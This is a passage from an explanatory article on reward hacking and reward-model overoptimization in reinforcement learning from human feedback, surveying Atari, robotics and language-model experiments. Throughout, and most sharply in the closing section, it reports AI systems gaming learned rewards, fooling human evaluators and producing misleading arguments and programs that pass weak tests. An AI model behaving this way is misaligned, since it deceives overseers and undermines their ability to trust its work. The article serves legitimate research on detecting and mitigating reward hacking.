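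People also made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the program's labels, scores fell little in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

Some human labels taught the wrong goal even though the contractors chose them deliberately. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked clips in which the character died as worse, although dying costs no points. The resulting agent was passive, which helped it stay alive but made it bad at collecting treasure. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. This resembles the endless rallies of 2017, when the reward model also overvalued keeping the ball in play, but here the feedback continued throughout training. The evidence on human-trained reward models comes from a single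 run per game.

The contractors, who seem to have been trying to help, favored clips in which the agent explored in promising directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behavior. More comparisons of the same kind would have made the problem worse.

Even with the program's labels, the agent kept failing in Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty. The agent never learned to surface, because staying down gave it more time to shoot enemies, and the extra points outweighed the penalty. Comparisons also record which clip is better but not by how much, so the reward model undervalued the large bonus for bringing rescued divers to the surface. With ongoing feedback the agent scored 500, against 12,400 for an agent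 trained on the game's own points. Ibarz and colleagues don't count this as reward hacking, but the agent did pursue a faulty reward, and more of the same feedback didn't correct it.

Human judgment failed in a different way in the robot hand example. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators were still giving feedback, and they approved of the behavior. A reward model could therefore predict their judgments perfectly and still reward the wrong behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

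### Two conclusions, four days apart

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that collecting feedback online "prevents" the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. By November 2018, the claim was narrower. Ibarz and colleagues reported persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback, and concluded that keeping a person in the training loop was "effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games". This did not rule out temporary exploits, which they had seen, and the conclusion covered only the games they had tested.

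Four days later, Leike and colleagues were more cautious in the agenda, which left open whether anyone could overcome reward gaming in practice. The two papers are compatible because the agenda is about much harder tasks than these nine games, where a 1.7-second clip usually shows whether something good has happened. The agenda's caution also fits the Atari evidence better than the phrase "a person in the training loop" does, since a program had done most of the labeling and the human labels had caused problems of their own.

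Leike sounded more confident in 2019. He told the Future of Life Institute that his team had seen agents find loopholes "again and again" without online feedback, and that training with a person in the loop avoids the problem. Researchers later tested this remedy directly by retraining reward models on exploits their agents had found.

In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, including Leike, Legg and Everitt, made a similar point about correcting exploits with additional feedback, but considered the wider problem "far from solved". Their example of how human feedback can mislead a reward model was the robot hand. More feedback from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behavior again.

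## Did exploitation appear when reward models were used to train language models?

Language models exploited frozen reward models much as the Atari agents had, with a clear case appearing within two years of the agenda. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its policy is its rule for choosing the next token, though the reward model scored only finished summaries.

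### Summaries that got worse with training

Labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, and reward modeling on these comparisons worked well. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

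To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers took an earlier version of theirs, kept it fixed and trained policies on it, some lightly and some very hard. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but with harder training labelers liked them less and less while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

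The over-optimized summaries do not read like human writing. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy produced a summary that included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by swearing and pleas for help. The researchers published eight such summaries, on subjects from gymnastics to unemployment, and all eight contain "???", "negatively effecting" and "pls". They still convey the rough gist of the posts.

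The begging may have started with a small error in the reward model. In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues added the question "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Many Reddit users do ask for advice, so a closing question is often a sign of a good summary, and a policy trained hard enough on this preference could learn to add a plea to every summary.

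Exploitation reached this level only when the team deliberately optimized harder against the reward model. On summaries from the team's main 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the reward model agreed with labelers 62% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other.

### Did dense language data help?

In the 2018 agenda, DeepMind's researchers hoped that dense language data might make unfamiliar inputs very rare. Some of the summarization results support this. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons only for Reddit posts, but their larger reward model agreed with labelers on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labelers agreed with one another. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model gave the original version a higher score 97% of the time. The model began as a language model trained on a large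 amount of text, which presumably helped.

The same kind of reward model also gave high scores to the text about the landlord who "postponees". The hope in the agenda was about natural language, but a policy can write any string of tokens, including ones that are not natural language. Unfamiliar inputs may well be rare in the texts people write, but this gives little protection because reinforcement learning searches for high scores wherever they are.

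The larger reward model also made errors on text similar to its training data. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three quarters of the time. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't obviously correct a bias toward longer summaries.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

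To study this decline, researchers need a measure of how hard they have optimized. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a trained policy's output probabilities differ from those of the policy it started as. For each output y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, then average over the outputs that the trained policy actually produces:

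KL = average of log(new probability of y / old probability of y)

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", each half the time, and training raises "yes" to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is 0 if the model is unchanged and large if it mostly writes things the original model would almost never have written. It doesn't measure whether the answers got better or worse.

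Best-of-n sampling also optimizes for predicted reward, but without training. The policy generates n answers, and the reward model selects the one with the highest predicted reward. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. The policy that wrote about the landlord had a divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, and for best-of-n sampling to match that, n would need to have more than a hundred digits. Developers often limit this divergence by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward, and Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of their training by changing this penalty.

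### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of the true reward in detail. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and held back the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the true reward. The gold model had the same role as the program that read the game score in the Atari experiments.

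Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in true reward over the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

For both methods, a reflects how quickly the true reward rises, and b reflects how strongly further optimization lowers it. Their values differ between the methods and depend on the reward model.

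The first curve peaks where its slope is zero. Multiplying out gives R = a d − b d², whose slope is a − 2b d. This is zero at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5.

| d | KL divergence | a d | b d² | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
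| 12 | 144 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

At d = 10 all the gains are gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than before anyone optimized it. (The values are chosen for easy arithmetic. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at about 4.5, and the gain falls back to zero at about 12.2. The decline past the peak is gentler than in the best-of-n formula. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They also caution against comparing the two methods by KL divergence, since reinforcement learning needs much more of it for the same improvement.

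The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. However, it was fitted to data rather than derived from a theory. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted well there too, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent the decline in quality, though the exact shape of that decline is less certain.

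### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers with a predicted reward 4 points above the mean will then have a true reward 2 points above the mean, on average, with noise accounting for the other 2 points. Choosing answers with higher predicted rewards would therefore still improve the true reward, but only half as much as predicted.

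Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores. The policy would then write answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps or even hurts. The white cloth problem is the same, except that the rewarded feature is a plain, unbroken surface instead of length.

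The experiment treats the gold model's judgment as correct by definition, so the curves leave out the harm that comes when human raters are fooled, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The gold model and the smaller ones also came from the same family of language models, so they may share errors that the curves would not reveal.

### Do better reward models help?

Gao and colleagues came close to fairly testing the agenda's claim that better reward models reduce gaming. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the reward model. Larger reward models gave higher true rewards, and b fell smoothly as size increased. The reinforcement learning results could be fitted with the same a for every size, so the whole improvement came from a weaker decline. In the invented example, halving b to 0.05 would move the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and double its height.

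More comparisons also helped. Reward models of every size did little better than chance on held-out data when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons raised the true reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

These results support the agenda's claim, but they don't show how much data is worth collecting. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a similar design and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured, for each model, the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. This peak was roughly a constant plus a term proportional to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

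A simplified model explains why growth would be so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. Even a perfect reader of the data could therefore do no better than pick the best of 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N random answers is about σ√(2 log N) above average, so collecting more answers brings smaller and smaller gains. With K for the KL divergence and p for the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the full result is

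gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization cannot raise this limit, though it can still lead to exploitation. More data lets developers optimize only slightly harder.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%, and increasing it by another 40% would take more than 60 billion comparisons. The precise law is uncertain because, for the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as one in √(log M), though a straight line in M fitted badly.

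The bound assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality. Online feedback is supposed to aim comparisons at the exploits a policy has just found, and the bound doesn't rule out faster progress from such comparisons.

### Do larger policies exploit more?

The agenda also said that more capable agents might be more likely to produce surprising unintended behavior. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained on the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between predicted and true reward was nearly the same.

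This is evidence against a large effect of policy size, but it comes from only two sizes, one just five times the other. Gao and colleagues didn't think either policy was capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that were.

Later work suggests that a policy doesn't have to be stronger than its evaluator to exploit it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training policies on scores from language models that reason before they grade. With enough training, a policy based on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B found patterns that got high scores from much stronger models, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The policy had many attempts and received a score for each, which can make up for a lack of ability. A larger reward model would have fewer loopholes, but a small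 policy might still find the rest.

### Is an accurate reward model enough?

The robot arm experiments showed that an accurate reward model can still be dangerous to optimize, and the danger can grow with the amount of optimization. For example, a reward model might give its highest score to one terrible answer in every 10,000 that the starting policy writes, and rank all the others perfectly. A test on 1,000 held-out comparisons would probably contain no such answer, so the model would seem flawless. Best-of-10 sampling would select a terrible answer only 0.1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 would select one 63% of the time, even though the KL divergence from the starting policy would be only 8.2 nats.

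Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal losses on held-out data were equally robust, whether their accuracy came from a larger model or more training data. This suggests that the loss can help rank similar reward models, but developers can't determine from it how much optimization any of them can withstand.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked what a reward function would need to be safe however hard an agent optimized it. David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 agenda. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair of policies exists, an increase in predicted reward can never reduce the true reward.

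Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward function that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A reward function that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must clean each room completely or not at all, because leaving out one room can at worst produce a tie.

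This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets a predicted reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too gets an average predicted reward of 0.5 and an average true reward of 1.5, so the two measures disagree about which robot is better.

Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is generally unavoidable. If all random policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose one policy is best by both true and predicted reward, and another is worst by both. Choosing between them at random, with adjustable odds, can produce every level of reward, so any other policy matches one such mixture on true reward and one on predicted reward. If those two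 mixtures differ, a mixture between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other. If they are the same for every policy, the two measures rank all policies identically.

Safe simplifications do exist for a finite set of policies, provided the policies differ in more than one direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this second condition to correct the original statement of the result. If the policies all lie along a line, any reward function that distinguishes them must rank them in one order or its reverse.

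The theorem is consistent with the agenda's argument that a suitable reward function always exists, because that argument concerns only the best policy. Skalse and colleagues consider the ranking of all policies, including the imperfect ones that training goes through and may stop at. They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend testing any policy trained on them before using it.

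They acknowledge that their standard is very strict. A reward function is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies the wrong way, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever encounter them. Laidlaw and colleagues give a looser definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Under it, a predicted reward that is correlated with the true one is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse, by the true reward, than a chosen reference policy. By this standard, an optimum at d = 8 in the earlier table would not count as hacking, because the policy is past its peak but still better than its starting point. Although the strict theorem rules out a guarantee of safety from an imperfect reward model, the experiments show how far policies can be optimized against particular models before performance declines.

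### Rules in place of reward models

For tasks with checkable answers, some developers have avoided the problem by using fixed rules instead of a learned reward model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this where possible because rules are resistant to manipulation. For example, the rules compared a mathematical answer with the known solution or ran a program against test cases. DeepSeek kept a learned reward model for other tasks, such as creative writing.

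*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, by rewarding only correct answers and the required format. The company avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", a problem the 2018 agenda had warned about.

Rule-based rewards became much more common after R1's success, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). But no rule can determine whether a reply is considerate, and the last stage of R1's training brought back learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).

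Rule-based rewards also leave gaps. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a checker that sees only the final answer gives the same reward for a sound proof, a lucky guess and a made-up argument that happens to end correctly. An agent that can edit the tests can also change them so that its work passes. Rules do remove the errors of a learned score, which is a considerable improvement for mathematics problems with one right answer.

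### Language models as judges

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use a language model to judge answers, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular question. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name the likely cause and say when to see a doctor. The judge's score serves as the reward, so policies can exploit the judge in the same way as a reward model.

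*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus random noise. The bias includes a preference for long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. Hacking occurs when training raises the score by increasing the bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early example in which models added lengthy evaluations of their own answers, and the judge wrongly scored the answers as meeting the criteria.

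*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics. Throughout training, two judges graded the models' answers to questions from other sources. One judge supplied the training reward, and the other was stronger and had no part in training. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. The design resembles that of Gao and colleagues, with a rubric and a judge in place of the small reward model. The stronger judge may still miss some of the hacking, because it is also a language model and some patterns fooled even GPT-4.1.

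The proposed remedy was to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy never trains on the same target for long. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training. Neither method removes the judge's own biases, so a policy can still raise its score by flattering the judge.

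## Does continuing human feedback during training stop exploitation?

The 2018 agenda's first remedy was to keep correcting the reward model with online feedback, whereas rules and judges replace it. Leike and colleagues argued that this should work because new comparisons adapt the reward model to the situations the agent now visits, and because a user watching the agent can spot and correct attempts to hack the reward model.

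Either claim could be true without the other, and experiments with simulated labels can test only the claim about the reward model's accuracy.

### Reward models that work for only one agent

Ibarz and colleagues trained new Atari agents from scratch on reward models that had already guided another agent to a good score, and some of the new agents exploited those models. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of failure in simpler environments. In each experiment, the researchers trained a first agent with online feedback, froze the resulting reward model and trained a new agent on it. A program supplied the feedback as comparisons, which it sampled from the Bradley-Terry formula using the true reward.

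In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward, minus a penalty for large actions. Each reward model was trained on 2,000 comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the first agent trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. At each setting, they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. When the first agents trained longer, they ran better, but the new agents ran worse.

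The likely reason is that a fast learner soon stops making mistakes. In an 8-million-step run, most clips showed good running, so the reward model learned little about bad running or the transition from one to the other. A new agent starts out running badly and needs sensible scores for that stage. Clips from the 1-million-step runs showed running of every quality. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. It fits the agenda's claim closely, because online feedback did adapt the reward model to the first agent's behavior, though it left the model less suited to behavior that agent had outgrown.

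Another environment, a 20-by-20 grid, shows the errors directly. A wall with a gap two cells wide runs across the middle, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons gave little information about the outside half, and the reward model sometimes scored an outside cell higher than any inside cell. These errors did not hurt the first agents' performance. But when the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each finished reward model, some of the new policies did much better than the first agents and almost as many did much worse, with true rewards close to zero. Averaging five reward models removed the failures because the models rarely overestimated the same cells.

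In a smaller grid, however, training the first agent for longer did not make new policies noticeably worse. McKinney and colleagues point out that the true rewards in their experiments were very simple, and that the same design choices might not help on harder tasks.

A reward model that can't train a second agent is no problem for someone who needs only the first agent, in the environment where it trained, because they can discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method learns a policy and uses the reward model as a training aid. But Leike and colleagues wanted two advantages from learning the reward separately. Developers could plug in a more capable agent later, and anyone who understood the reward function would know what the agent was optimizing for. A reward model that is accurate only for the behavior one agent went through in training offers neither advantage,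 unless people resume giving feedback whenever the agent changes.

### Fresh labels for language models

Experiments on language models add evidence from human labelers to the evidence from simulated ones. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers picked the best of four outputs. In the online runs, they kept judging the current policy's outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training. In the offline runs, labelers judged only text from the original model.

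With 60,000 labels in each condition, labelers preferred the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts. In the style tasks, 5,000 offline labels worked as well as 5,000 online ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs very little data. They kept the style policies within 6 to 10 nats of the original model, which left less distributional shift for online feedback to correct.

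The advantage in summarization may be smaller than it looks. Human labels were too expensive for many repeated runs, and the results vary a good deal. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except as noise. A 64% preference is close enough to an even split that noise of this size matters.

Anthropic ran a better-controlled comparison. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe retraining the reward model and the policy roughly once a week, then using the new policies to collect more preference comparisons from crowdworkers. Their reward models were least reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data on very good answers, and a policy trained to get high scores was a convenient source of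 them.

To separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter assistants with identical settings. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split equally among answers from the early models, answers selected by a reward model and answers from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The selected answers, which did not come from reinforcement learning, may partly explain this result, but the size of the dataset can't.

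Even so, the weekly updates did not make the reward model reliable. During training, crowdworkers' ratings of the online policies did not match the reward model's predictions, and Bai and colleagues traced a significant part of the mismatch to distributional shift. As the policies improved, their answers also became harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers but only 67% of comparisons between the online policies' answers, which differed more subtly.

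An earlier stage of the project shows that continued feedback can still leave out examples the reward model needs. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and chose the *more* harmful of two replies, which steered each conversation toward bad behavior. The comparisons therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but hardly any thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Collecting more comparisons in this way would not have supplied the missing examples. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

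### Four rounds of correction

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how overoptimization changes when developers repeat the whole cycle of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large gold model stood in for people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, the researchers collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model, froze it and trained a policy on it.

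In the first round, the true reward collapsed and fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. This held even when the reward model learned only from the newest comparisons, so the improvement did not depend on having four times as much data. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. But the gains shrank after the third round, and a gap between predicted and true reward remained after the fourth under every method tested.

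These results are more encouraging than those of McKinney and colleagues because the best version restarted the policy in every round, which tested each reward model on a policy that had not trained alongside it. The results probably differ because a language model already trained to follow instructions starts fairly close to good behavior, while a new HalfCheetah agent starts from random movements.

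Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what online feedback usually means. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its outputs varied too little for training to find better ones. Starting instead from a blend of the previous round's policy and the one it had been trained from gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

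In the invented example of the table-clearing robot, one corrected score was enough to make the robot stop dropping the white cloth. That assumes it still sometimes clears the table. A robot that drops the cloth every time can't discover that clearing the table now scores higher. The developer therefore has to correct an exploit through online feedback before the policy settles on it, or go back to an earlier policy.

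### Repairing a reward instead of learning one

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies online feedback to a reward function that a person has written by hand. Such functions are often right about most behavior and badly wrong about a few cases. In a highway simulation, for example, a reward for high average speed taught autonomous cars to block the on-ramp, since cars that could not merge did not slow the traffic. *Repairing Reward Functions* keeps the original function and learns a correction:

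corrected reward = hand-written reward + correction

The correction starts at zero. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the corrected reward and compares its behavior with that of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers. It then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far, with two penalties. One discourages any change where the original function already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the other encourages lowering the score of the worse behavior instead of raising that of the better one.

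The table-clearing robot shows why it matters whether a correction raises one score or lowers another. Suppose its predicted rewards come from a hand-written function that gives 15 for the cloth, 9 for clearing the table and 8 for leaving a cup, and the reference policy always leaves a cup. People prefer the forgotten cup to the cloth. Raising the cup's score to 16 would match this preference, but the robot would then learn to leave a cup. Lowering the cloth's score to 4 would also match it, and would make clearing the table the best option. In a gridworld test without the two penalties, the algorithm made the mistake of raising scores, and overvalued whatever the reference policy did.

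The paper also proves that if training produces the same policy two rounds in a row, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. By the second round, the comparisons already include that policy against the reference policy, and the corrected reward is consistent with all of them. Since the trained policy is the best one according to the corrected reward, the reference policy can't have won those comparisons. The proof assumes exhaustive comparisons, perfect training and a judge who makes no mistakes. It also doesn't cover policies nobody compared. If the hand-written function gave clearing the table only 7 points, the robot would settle on leaving a cup, match the reference policy and never learn that a better option existed.

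In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and in a version of the tomato gridworld, the method did at least as well as the alternatives within the number of comparisons tested, and usually needed fewer comparisons. It depended on a reasonable starting reward function, and failed in the gridworld when the researchers began with a random one.

They then repeated the test that McKinney and colleagues had recommended and trained new policies on the repaired rewards. The new policies came close to the best achievable performance in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, traffic performance stayed as good or improved, and the pandemic policy improved. In the insulin task, where the original reward had put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, performance eventually got worse. After about as much training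 as the repair had used, the insulin policy began exploiting errors in the reward that no comparison had corrected. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

This improves on a reward that only the first agent can use. But a developer who trains a more capable agent on the repaired reward will probably optimize that reward harder, and would then need more feedback.

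### Can people see the exploit?

All of these simulations used a judge who could not be misled, so they do not test Wei Dai's objection that human judgment may become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. In his comment on Vika's post, Dai added that a very intelligent AI system might create such conditions itself by changing the user's surroundings in pursuit of reward.

Leike replied that people in the loop would have to recognize when their judgment was unreliable and ask for help or defer to some other process. He left the problem out of the paper because its aim was to align one agent with one user, which he considered the hardest technical part.

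Dai replied that the two problems can't be separated so neatly. He imagined a user that is itself an AI system, whose preferences make sense for familiar inputs but are a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses for everything else. An agent that pursues those random guesses is following the user's preferences, yet few people would call it aligned. Dai allowed that assuming a reliable user might be good practice for the full problem, provided researchers said clearly what would remain unsolved.

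His objection describes people much as the agenda describes reward models. Both are reliable on cases similar to those they have learned from, but optimization can push them beyond that range. New comparisons can shift the reward model's reliable range as the agent's behavior changes, but they don't shift the user's.

A system doesn't need to be very intelligent to fool a human judge. In 2017, OpenAI's simulated robot hand fooled evaluators by only appearing to grasp an object, even though they were watching its current behavior, as online feedback requires.

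### The summaries that labelers liked too much

The summarizers trained by Ziegler and colleagues are a less clear-cut case. After online training, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which are implausible margins for a small model that mostly copied. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

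The summaries that copied text were more often accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original model. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, but the researchers did not think this explained why labelers liked copied text so much more than good human summaries. They suspected that some labelers were just checking whether the text had been copied, since that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

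Online feedback made the copying harder to notice. Labels had to arrive quickly enough to keep training going, so the reward model had often trained on some of a careless labeler's work before anyone identified the labeler. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as the reason they failed to detect and penalize the copying. They recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model frozen between batches, which makes the feedback less current but leaves time to check the labels. Bai and colleagues later used a similar schedule, and Wolf and colleagues tested one in simulation.

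Another incident in the same project shows that spotting bad behavior isn't enough if the correction never reaches the policy. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Labelers correctly followed their instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but with the sign reversed, those ratings soon trained the policy to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a training run.

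### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training changes people's ability to judge, which neither of the previous cases does. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

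For the questions, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another on a general model of chatbot users' preferences. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

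| Task and training reward | Rise in answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

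The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three. The policies had learned to make wrong answers look right. They invented statistics, picked out misleading quotations and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator recognized only the untrained model's program as wrong.

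Lack of effort by evaluators doesn't explain the results, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness instead, the share of correct answers went up and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. The policies therefore learned to be convincing because of flaws in the training reward.

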